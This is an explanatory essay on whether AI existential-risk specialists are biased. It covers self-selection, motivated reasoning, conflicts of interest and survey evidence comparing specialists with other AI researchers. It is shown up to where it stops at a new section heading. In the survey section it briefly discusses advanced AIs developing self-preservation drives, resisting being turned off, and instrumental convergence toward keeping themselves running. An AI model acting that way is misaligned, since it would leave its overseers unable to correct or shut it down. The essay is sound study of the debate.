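# Are AI Risk Specialists Biased? Self-Selection, Motivated Reasoning and Conflicts of Interest

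## What does it mean to call an expert on AI risk biased?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For example, a system might pursue goals its makers never intended and cannot correct, or a government or group might use a powerful system to kill vast numbers of people. Estimates of the probability differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who have studied the question for years.

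Because estimates of AI risk differ so widely, much of the public argument is about the people who make them. Sceptics say that those who study the danger were frightened before they started and mostly know one another. Those who study it reply that many who play it down earn their living from AI. Both sides call this "bias", but the word covers at least four different charges, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

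### The people involved

Risk specialists are people who work mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Some run experiments on AI models, some make forecasts and some work on policy. In 2025, probably somewhat more than a thousand people did this work full-time, at non-profits, universities, government institutes and AI companies.

AI researchers, meaning people who research machine learning or AI generally, far outnumber risk specialists, and most of them do not work on risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) compares them to cement experts, who aren't qualified by that knowledge to decide where a building's emergency exits should go. Yampolskiy is a risk specialist himself, and the comparison suits his side. It is fair up to a point, but whether AI will ever be powerful enough to be dangerous depends partly on how AI works, which AI researchers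 do know something about.

AI developers are the companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the people with a financial stake in them. These companies employ many risk specialists, so someone who warns about a product may also own part of the company that sells it.

Two communities come up often in this debate. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. The rationalist community overlaps with it, centres on the discussion site LessWrong, and was early in discussing the dangers of advanced AI. Many risk specialists belong to one or both, but some belong to neither, and many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare instead.

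Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. They are a useful comparison group here because a 2022 tournament compared their estimates of extinction risk with those of specialists.

### Self-selection

Nearly all the members of a cycling club will say their town needs more cycle lanes. They joined because they already liked cycling, so nobody had to persuade them after they joined, and none of them need have reasoned badly. This is called self-selection. People join a group partly because of what they already believe, so the group's opinion reflects who chose to join. Surveys can have a similar problem, called non-response bias, when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't.

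In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) accuse several groups of bias. They argue that people become AI researchers largely because they believe AI can change the world, which gives them some reason to think it could change the world for the worse. They also argue that people already worried about extinction may be more inclined to become amateur or professional forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism. These suspicions about who joins are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure how strong the effect is.

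### Motivated reasoning

To accuse people of motivated reasoning is to say that they weigh evidence so as to reach a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. The classic account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to arrive at a particular answer. People who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that favour it, and may build new theories from what they find. The search feels fair to them because they do not notice that they have recalled only part of what they know.

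Her everyday example is coffee. Among women who read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women, heavy consumers found it less convincing than light consumers did. Heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ, and even among the women the gap appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. So the doubts came from those who stood to lose something if the article was right. A prior belief among heavy consumers that caffeine was harmless would not explain this pattern, because men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as women.

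Kunda argued that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they accept the unwelcome conclusion when they can't. In a second caffeine experiment, people threatened by a study's findings rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they could still tell its stronger points from its weaker ones.

The need to seem reasonable restrains people less when they can easily build a respectable case for the answer they prefer. A large enough trial could more or less settle whether caffeine causes a disease. But clever, well-informed people can defend either a very high or a very low probability of extinction from AI, so that need holds both camps back less than it would elsewhere.

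What each party wants to believe is also less obvious than it seems. Someone who has spent ten years on AI risk may want the risk to be real, because otherwise those years were wasted. But the same person presumably wants to live and wants their children to grow up, which is a reason to hope the risk is not real. A developer's wishes conflict less, because a safe product is both more pleasant to believe in and easier to sell. Yampolskiy, drawing on the risk researcher Seth Baum, adds that people have a non-financial reason to reject the prospect of machines that outperform them, because such machines threaten their sense of their own worth.

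As Kunda conceded, most experiments on how people judge unwelcome evidence cannot fully separate the influence of people's wishes from that of their prior beliefs, though the few that tried to rule out prior belief found much the same pattern. An outside observer cannot tell whether a risk specialist who dismisses a reassuring paper is protecting a career or doubting a surprising result, as anyone would who had strong reasons to expect the opposite.

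### Conflict of interest

A garage that inspects your car and would also do the repairs has a conflict of interest, even if the mechanic is scrupulously honest and the brakes really need replacing.

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. Thompson was writing about medicine, where the primary interest is something like patients' welfare or the soundness of research. The secondary interest is typically money, but he also counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), he stressed that a conflict is "not an occurrence but a set of circumstances", so it exists whether or not it sways anyone.

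The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which builds on Thompson's work, treats the finding that someone has a conflict of interest as a judgement about the situation that does not reflect on the professional in it, though it can sound like an accusation made without evidence. Rules on conflicts are deliberately written not to depend on motives, because outsiders can rarely work out what someone's motives were, and a serious attempt would mean prying into their private affairs. Asking the person would not help much either. In experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. They seem to have believed their own biased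 assessments. A conflict of interest can thus lead to motivated reasoning, so an expert's sincerity is weak evidence that they are unbiased.

There is also field evidence, at least from medicine. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Among reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is very large, though some of it may be innocent, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

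Developers are the obvious example of a conflict of interest in AI. Yampolskiy likens them to the tobacco and oil industries and thinks any ethics panel would flag their position. But by the same definition, a specialist whose salary, grants and reputation depend on other people taking the risk seriously also has a conflict. Thompson concentrated on money because it is easier to count and regulate, and he did not think it more corrupting than other interests.

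Conflicts of interest vary in severity, according to Thompson. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is worth more, when the tie is longer and closer, and when the person has more discretion. Judged by value alone, someone with a large shareholding in an AI company has a more severe conflict than a researcher on a non-profit salary. But both have a lot of discretion, because there is no conventional method for estimating the chance that AI will end humanity, and conventional methods are what limit the influence of a secondary interest.

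### Homogeneity

The charge of homogeneity is that a group's members are so alike in background, reading or outlook that their agreement should count for much less than agreement among the same number of independent people. Similarly, if four colleagues separately tell you that the office is closing, but all four heard it from the same person, you really have only one report.

Goldman used rumours as an example, along with a guru whose followers copy his every opinion, and he worked out exactly when a second opinion is worth having. Say that one expert, X, believes some claim, and you then learn that Y believes it too. Y's agreement is further evidence only if

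If X believes a claim, Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether X was right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y can learn the argument from X and still be partly independent, provided Y looked for flaws in it and would have spotted at least some of X's mistakes.

Critics of risk specialists often have demographic similarity in mind instead. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the complaint that people who worry about extinction from AI come mainly from elite universities and are predominantly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds. The worry is that such a group may have blind spots, such as failing to notice harms to other people. This is reasonable, but it does not settle Goldman's question, because the demographic similarity of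 a group does not determine whether its members are all repeating one guru. The paper also presents the complaint as part of a stereotype, and warns that the supposed camps in the AI debate overlap and disagree internally.

### Why outsiders end up judging the speaker

Scientists in every field choose their subject, want to be right and need funding. In most fields this does limited damage, because sooner or later somebody checks the results. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals of the experts, signs of interest or bias, and track record. He thinks the last may be the best. For example, only someone who knows astronomy can say in 2000 whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether the prediction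 was right.

Forecasts of extinction from AI can't be checked against outcomes, because it has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to score them. The usual substitute is a reference class, a set of similar past events that supplies a starting probability, as past accidents do for a car insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no usable reference class, because neither the extinction of animal species nor the industrial revolution is informative about losing control of a superintelligent machine. Freitas Groff (2023) was more hopeful and tried several classes. He estimated the starting probability of human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. He concluded that there are grounds for concern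 that don't rest on speculation. But a range this wide doesn't help identify biased forecasters, because very different estimates fit within it.

Superforecasters have a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor offer a thought experiment against relying on it. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the true probabilities. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score (both are standard ways of grading probabilities). These figures depend on the setup, in which few forecasts concern very rare events. A test made up entirely of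 such events would reveal the second forecaster's error much sooner, but ordinary track records contain few of them.

Specialists do make short-term predictions that people can check, such as what AI systems will be able to do in two years. A good record on these is some evidence of good judgment, but it gives only limited support to claims about extinction.

Most of the other items on Goldman's list are also of little help. The arguments are technical, and each side disputes the other's premises. Counting how many experts hold each view works badly if the experts are too alike. Credentials in AI research mostly certify skill at building systems, so they don't settle who counts as an expert on the danger. That leaves interests and biases, which take up so much of the debate because outsiders can find out about them fairly easily. But Goldman's rule for using them applies only when an outsider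 has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the rival and nothing else to go on. The outsider should then trust the rival more. In the debate over AI risk, each side can plausibly accuse the other of bias.

A group is biased if something other than the evidence has pushed its opinions in a particular direction. Its conclusions may still be true, just as hypochondriacs sometimes fall ill. A separate question is whether the origin of a belief can take away our justification for holding it, as what philosophers call debunking arguments maintain.

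## How could a field fill up with worried people without anyone reasoning badly?

Self-selection can affect a field when people decide whether to join it, when outsiders decide whom to consult about it, and when people decide which arguments are worth their time.

### Who joins

Few people would devote a career to a danger they considered negligible. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in three may feel they should work on preventing it, while someone who puts it at one in a million will probably work on something else. So worried people will join the field at a higher rate even if everyone has weighed the evidence fairly.

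Suppose 1,000 people have the skills to become AI risk specialists, and the more worried each of them is about AI, the more likely they are to enter the field.

| View of the risk | People in the pool | Share who enter | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Medium | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Low | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 38 |

Of the 38 specialists, 20 (53%) rate the risk high, compared with 10% of the pool, though nobody changed their mind. The gap looks even bigger in probabilities. If "high" means a 50% chance of catastrophe, "medium" 10% and "low" 1%, the median estimate is 1% in the pool and 50% among the specialists.

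Now suppose that opinion in the pool shifts, perhaps because of alarming new evidence, so that 150 people rate the risk high, 300 medium and 550 low. At the same entry rates, the share of specialists who rate it high rises only to 63%. The number of worried people in the pool has grown by half, but a journalist who polled specialists would see only a somewhat larger majority. The share could also reach almost 63% with no change of opinion. If higher salaries drew in 30% of the original 100 worried people instead of 20%, they would make up 30 of 48 specialists.

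The general rule is a multiplication:

The ratio of worried to unworried specialists equals the ratio of worried to unworried people in the pool they come from, multiplied by how many times more likely the worried people are to join the field.

In the original example, the pool has one worried person for every six unworried ones, and the worried are 40 times as likely to join, so the field has 20 worried specialists for every three unworried. Anyone who knew how much more likely the worried were to join could work out the pool's views from the specialists'. Nobody knows this figure for AI risk, so agreement within the field is weak evidence of how convincing the case for concern is, and opinion in the pool is better evidence.

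But most people in the pool may have given the question only ten minutes' thought. Ideally you would ask people who had studied AI risk without having chosen to, but such people are hard to find.

### Whom outsiders consult

An outsider who wants a probability of catastrophe has to rely on people who have estimated one, and people who think the danger is remote seldom do. If they did, the outsider would probably give their estimates little weight because they had spent little time on the subject, but they had spent little time on it because they thought the risk was low. The outsider therefore unintentionally chooses whom to listen to partly by how high they think the risk is.

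Similarly, someone who asked only people with years of experience studying ghosts whether ghosts exist would hear mostly from ghost hunters. Few physicists investigate haunted houses, because they don't expect to find anything there.

This is a reason to expect risk specialists' estimates to be higher than those of equally able and well-informed people who didn't start out worried. The specialists are still worth listening to, because they know things about AI risk that other people don't. Setting a stricter standard for experts can make the problem worse. If we trust only people who have shown that they can think carefully about strange futures, we will tend to leave out careful thinkers who doubt that the future will be strange, or that anyone today can do much about it, because they have little reason to demonstrate that skill.

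The economist Philip Trammell described a related filter in a blog post called *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* People who find the opening arguments for an idea unconvincing tend to stop there. Those who have worked through all the arguments therefore mostly believe the idea, whether or not it is true.

To see how strong this filter could be, suppose the case for danger takes five steps to explain, and at each step 60% of those still listening find it plausible enough to continue. Of 1,000 people who start, about 78 reach the end, and they agree with nearly everything they have heard. A specialist can then truthfully say that almost everyone who has engaged with the arguments accepts them and that the other 922 people have not engaged properly, while a critic can truthfully say that more than nine in ten people who looked at the case gave up on it.

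The 922 may have been wrong to give up. Perhaps the fourth step would have answered the objection that put them off at the second. But the near-unanimity of the other 78 doesn't show whether they were. It would be more useful to know how many people left at each step, and why.

### Which arguments get developed

Forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) recommended Trammell's post in his essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. Sempere put the chance of "doom" at around 10%, and was trying to explain his unease with much higher estimates, such as 80% by 2070. One of his main reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

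He quoted a casual discussion among members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group, which included a comparison with Christian apologists, who defend the faith by argument. Apologists, like libertarians and Marxists, often sincerely feel that they win every debate, because their FAQ covers all the common objections with answers their opponents have never heard. But far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on rebutting its defenders, so the available arguments will seem to favor Christianity even to a fair-minded reader.

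The same discussion described people "bouncing off" the subject of AI risk. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk can't be above one in a million will work on something else rather than spend years in the field as a dissenter. The examples were neuroscientists who doubted that larger versions of existing systems would produce the important abilities, machine-learning engineers who found progress slow, and policy people who expected AI to be basically safe by default. (Progress since 2023 has weakened the first two views.) If asked for their reasons, such people would probably give weak objections that specialists could already answer well. Given years to work on their case, they might produce a much stronger one, so the best argument for scepticism may be one that nobody has written.

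Sempere had also heard very worried people say that every newcomer has an idiosyncratic reason for doubt, and that they can convince each newcomer, but only by talking to them individually. Each of these conversations sets one person's first thoughts against the accumulated work of a whole community. The specialist might therefore win every conversation even if the newcomers' objections, taken together, outweighed the specialist's case.

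How much this imbalance of effort matters depends on how thoroughly both sides have searched for arguments. People have argued about AI risk for more than two decades, and an imbalance does less harm late in a search than early on, because the thousandth argument is likely to matter less than the tenth. AI researchers also far outnumber risk specialists, and many of them would be glad to have a decisive rebuttal. And if the concern were justified, you would expect to find many arguments for it. These are good reasons to think the imbalance is smaller than the comparison with apologists suggests. But few people have made a career of looking for reasons not to worry, and an AI researcher's quick rebuttal is no substitute for a research programme.

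Selection can also hide arguments for concern. A specialist who found an easy way to build a catastrophically dangerous system would have a strong argument that the risk is high, and an equally strong reason not to publish it. Such hidden arguments would lead outsiders to underestimate the risk, but outsiders can't tell how many exist, so they shouldn't give this possibility much weight.

### The parallel with philosophers of religion

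Philosophers have had a similar dispute for years, with better data. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who specialize in arguments about God, are theists.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited completed. Of those who answered the question about God, 66.9% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 18.9% theism. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, the figure for theism was 69.5%, according to the essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* Older surveys show the same pattern. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares four of them, including De Cruz's own, in which between 60% and 73% of philosophers of religion were theists. In the three that also covered other philosophers, between 12% and 24% of those outside the specialism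 were theists.

If philosophers of religion are right about God, everyone else should defer to them, as a patient defers to a cardiologist, but the majority of believers among them means very little if believers simply choose to study religion. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey*, a 2012 blog post, records philosophers debating whether non-experts should accept the specialists' consensus and whether dissenting specialists should become less confident. The main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias could explain the consensus. The magazine First Things, in *arguments for believers* (2012), quoted De Cruz as saying that she first took her results to show mainly confirmation bias, with each side giving high ratings to the arguments it already agreed with. A colleague's more detailed analysis then persuaded her that specialising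 in the subject made a difference too.

Her 2018 study is the most useful for AI risk, because she asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising, and 33% philosophical interest. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. So self-selection was common, but few people admitted to joining to promote a conclusion.

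The figures on changes of belief allow a rough estimate of what the field would look like if nobody had changed their mind. Of the respondents to De Cruz's survey, 85 were theists and 33 were atheists or agnostics. Eleven of the theists had once been non-believers, and 12 of the atheists and agnostics had once been believers. That implies that 86 of these 118 people (73%) started out as believers and 85 (72%) ended up as theists. The conversions nearly cancelled out, so the theist majority seems to come from who entered the field.

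These conversions are easy to misuse as evidence for atheism or theism, because the direction they seem to favour depends on how they are counted. De Cruz points out that atheists and agnostics were much more likely to be former believers (12 of 33) than theists were to be former non-believers (11 of 85). Counting from where people started seems to favour theism instead, since 11 of 32 non-believers gained a belief in God and only 12 of 86 believers lost theirs. The numbers are small, and both counts leave out people who quit the field after changing their minds. Some people may also have converted first and specialised because of it.

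Respondents also reported changes short of outright conversion. About 16% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, another 16% said theirs had become less extreme, and only 18% reported little or no change. De Cruz takes this as a sign that prejudice is less of a problem in the field than critics assume. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because someone engaged in motivated reasoning would also be likely to end up with a more sophisticated version of what they already believed.

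De Cruz doesn't think that self-selection alone should make a philosopher less confident. Learning that you took up a subject because of your upbringing is no reason to think you are bad at it. She worries more about the options that nobody in the field has examined, such as the many religious views that are neither Christian nor atheist. Her analogy is a puzzle book that offers three possible answers. You choose one after careful thought, then find that someone has torn out pages listing 27 more. You should now be less sure of your choice, even though you judged the three fairly. If Sempere's complaint is right, the field of AI risk may likewise be missing the best arguments on the other side, and that is a bigger problem than specialists having been worried when they arrived.

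### Replies to the selection argument

Self-selection also affects sceptics. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone has a reason not to help build it, so the people who do build it may be less worried than average. Suppose that, in the same pool of 1,000, 2% of those who rate the risk high join AI companies to make systems more capable, along with 5% of those who rate it medium and 6% of those who rate it low. That gives 53 employees, of whom 4% rate the risk high and 68% rate it low. An outsider who polled these employees and the 38 specialists could find that the two groups of experts disagree sharply, even though both came from the same pool and nobody had learned anything new. Real entry rates are surely messier, since some people join AI companies because they are worried.

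*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* applies the same reasoning to philosophy. It concedes that believers are more likely to take up philosophy of religion, but argues that religious students may avoid philosophy altogether if introductory courses seem hostile to their faith. In that case, selection would also partly explain the profession's atheist majority. This is plausible, though the essay offers no data on who stays away. Similarly, you can't correct for selection among AI risk specialists by treating AI researchers as neutral.

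Another reply is that a field can select its members heavily and still be right. Hardly anyone becomes an evolutionary biologist while believing that God made each species separately. Evolutionary biologists also have a large stock of ready answers to creationists, and one of the Samotsvety forecasters remembered once using such a collection. The comparison with apologists would make these biologists look suspicious, yet they are correct. The fossil and genetic evidence for evolution would be just as good if they had all been brought up as ardent Darwinists. So selection means that agreement among the people who study a question no longer supports their conclusion, but it leaves the rest of the evidence as it was.

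This helps risk specialists less than it helps biologists, because much of the evidence about extinction is indirect. The forecaster placed AI risk somewhere between evolutionary biology and Time Cube, a notorious crank theory, and thought selection was a significant consideration for AI risk. That placement is fair only for the more speculative parts of the case. Claims about how existing AI systems behave are much closer to evolutionary biology, because a sceptic can rerun the experiment.

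The most important reply is that specialists may have become worried by studying the evidence. Suppose all 1,000 people in the original pool had been equally likely to enter the field. Of the 38 specialists, about 4 would have rated the risk high when they started, 11 medium and 23 low. If they spent two years studying AI and many of them became alarmed, the field could end up with 20, 15 and 3, the same split that self-selection produced. A survey taken then could not distinguish this field from the one in which nobody learned anything, but this field's majority would deserve far more weight.

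People do sometimes become worried about AI by studying it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, was founded in 2000 to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that such AI would turn out well, and became worried only after examining that assumption more closely. Self-selection for concern can't explain his change of mind, though one case doesn't show how common such changes are.

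### Telling selection from learning

The most direct test would be to record people's views before they enter the field and follow them for several years. If selection explains the concern, new entrants should already be much more worried than their peers, and their views should change little afterwards. If learning explains it, they should start out close to their peers and become more worried as they study. Researchers would also have to follow people who leave, because if doubters quit, the field will look increasingly convinced even if nobody changes their mind. Asking specialists to recall their earlier views, as De Cruz did, is easier but less reliable, since people may misremember how worried they used to be.

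A randomised trial would remove the effect of entry rates. Researchers could select a few hundred computer scientists at random, pay half to spend three months studying the arguments about AI risk, and pay the other half to study something unrelated. The pay would need to be high enough to keep people who found the first week unconvincing, or Trammell's filter would operate inside the experiment. The researchers would also need to commission sceptical material as carefully argued as the specialists' own, which might mean paying capable sceptics to work on it for a year or two. If the new arguments were much better than the existing sceptical ones, that would itself support Sempere's complaint.

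A rougher test is to look at people whose employers assigned them to the subject, such as civil servants moved to an AI safety unit or academics asked to review the evidence. They didn't take on the work because they were already worried. If they usually become about as worried as people who chose the field, selection can't be the whole explanation.

A rise in concern would still not prove that the evidence had caused it, since new colleagues can also change a person's mind. Sempere suspected this had happened to people who became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. One way to separate the two influences is to have some participants study the evidence at home without meeting any specialists. Another is to look at when opinions change, because people who are following the evidence should become less worried after a reassuring result as well as more worried after an alarming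 one.

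## Do surveys show that risk specialists are selected for concern?

In surveys, risk specialists report much more worry about AI than other AI researchers do. That gap alone could arise because worried people enter the field or because studying the risks makes people worried. One survey also asked how much thought respondents had given the subject, and another included an experiment that tried to change their minds. However, most people invited to these surveys didn't respond.

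### How far apart the groups are

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared specialists with other researchers most directly. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship called ERA. About 10% replied, which gave 111 respondents. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the average ratings for six of them:

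| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
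| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

(Field's survey actually defined the AI in the second statement more strictly, as better at science and engineering than the best human scientists.)

Safety researchers and academics differed widely on whether the risks are overstated, with averages 1.7 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. But the academics' average was close to the midpoint of 3, so they were divided on the question, and most did not dismiss the risks. The two groups also came fairly close to agreeing that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They disagreed much more about whether people could simply switch such a system off.

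The safety researchers' averages are all exact numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Most of those in the sample came from the ERA fellowship. One more respondent who strongly agreed that the risks are overstated would have raised the average from 1.57 to 2.0. Field was also an ERA fellow, and the fellowship paid for the survey, which is a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. By the same arithmetic, there were about 14 industry respondents, so the 0.3-point gap between industry and academia could easily be due to chance and is weak evidence about the influence of money.

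The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is probably real, because it is large and appears on several statements. But seven people, most of whom passed through one programme, can't show how big it is across the field.

### What AI researchers in general think

If selection explains the specialists' concern, the people they were drawn from should be much less worried. The longest-running survey of AI researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 it tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. It offered each person $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

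Each respondent was randomly given one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

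The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones.

The answers are also slightly inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question. But if a change of wording can double the median, a difference of a few percentage points between two groups doesn't mean much.

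AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 5% as the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome in both 2016 and 2022, though it notes that another team got 2% with a similar question. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports an older poll that gave about a one in three chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad". That figure is much higher, but "bad" covers many outcomes well short of extinction.

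The typical AI researcher is less worried than the typical specialist, but does not consider the danger negligible. So AI researchers don't resemble the pool in the earlier selection model, where the median estimate was 1%.

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents' forecast of when machines would have an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet their median estimates of extinction risk did not change, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. This suggests that seeing AI improve is not enough to make researchers afraid of it. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the two original ones had very similar opinions to the rest.

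Opinion may have changed since then. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, sums up their views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The 2023 survey and the newer one asked different questions and may have sampled different kinds of researchers. But if AI researchers as a whole have become more worried, self-selection into risk research can't be the reason, because most of them never specialised in risk.

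AI researchers are a self-selected group too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This does not necessarily lower the surveys' estimates of risk because, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, believing that AI is powerful is also a reason to fear it.

### Are people who have thought more about it more worried?

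AI Impacts also asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 9% among people who had thought about this a lot and 5% among people who had thought about it little. The median was 5% among respondents in both academia and industry.

You would expect the difference between 9% and 5% if people learn that AI is dangerous by thinking about it. You would also expect it from selection alone, since a researcher whose first guess is 20% has a better reason to keep reading about the subject than one whose first guess is 0.1%. AI Impacts didn't record what its respondents initially believed, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

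The size of the difference is more useful. The median among people who had thought a lot is less than double the median among those who had thought little, so neither learning nor selection seems to have much effect among ordinary AI researchers. This is weak evidence against the view that anyone who looks at the arguments properly will end up alarmed. But AI Impacts' example of having thought "a lot" was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", a low standard that someone could meet in a weekend. Years of full-time study might have a larger effect.

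Field instead measured familiarity with ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

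Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. However, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The sample also includes the safety researchers, who know such terms because of their jobs and may produce part of the correlation by themselves.

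Trammell's filter is a more basic problem, because people who find the opening arguments unconvincing stop before they learn the vocabulary. A sceptic could also turn Field's argument against the specialists and say that their fears come from not knowing enough about how AI works. The safety researchers in Field's sample were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning ideas. Neither Field's inference nor the sceptic's is safe without knowing whether the opinion or the knowledge came first.

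An experiment can get around this, and Field ran a small one. After rating the nine statements, respondents were randomly assigned one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future
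- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the comparison

When they rated the statements again, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four readings had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, but it didn't clearly change their minds either.

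The small effect is only weak evidence against the idea that specialists are worried because of what they have learned. The excerpt took less than five minutes to read, and few people become worried about anything that quickly. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect. It is good evidence that a short article won't turn a sceptic into a risk specialist, but it doesn't show what two years of study would do.

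*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a less controlled example. It polled an audience at Harvard, whose estimates of the risk were already high before the event and rose the same evening. But everyone there had chosen to come, and people who go to an event about a danger may be unusually ready to hear that it is worse than they thought. The poll also doesn't show whether the rise lasted.

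### What people are asked

Some disagreements between surveys that look like differences in who answered are really differences in the question.

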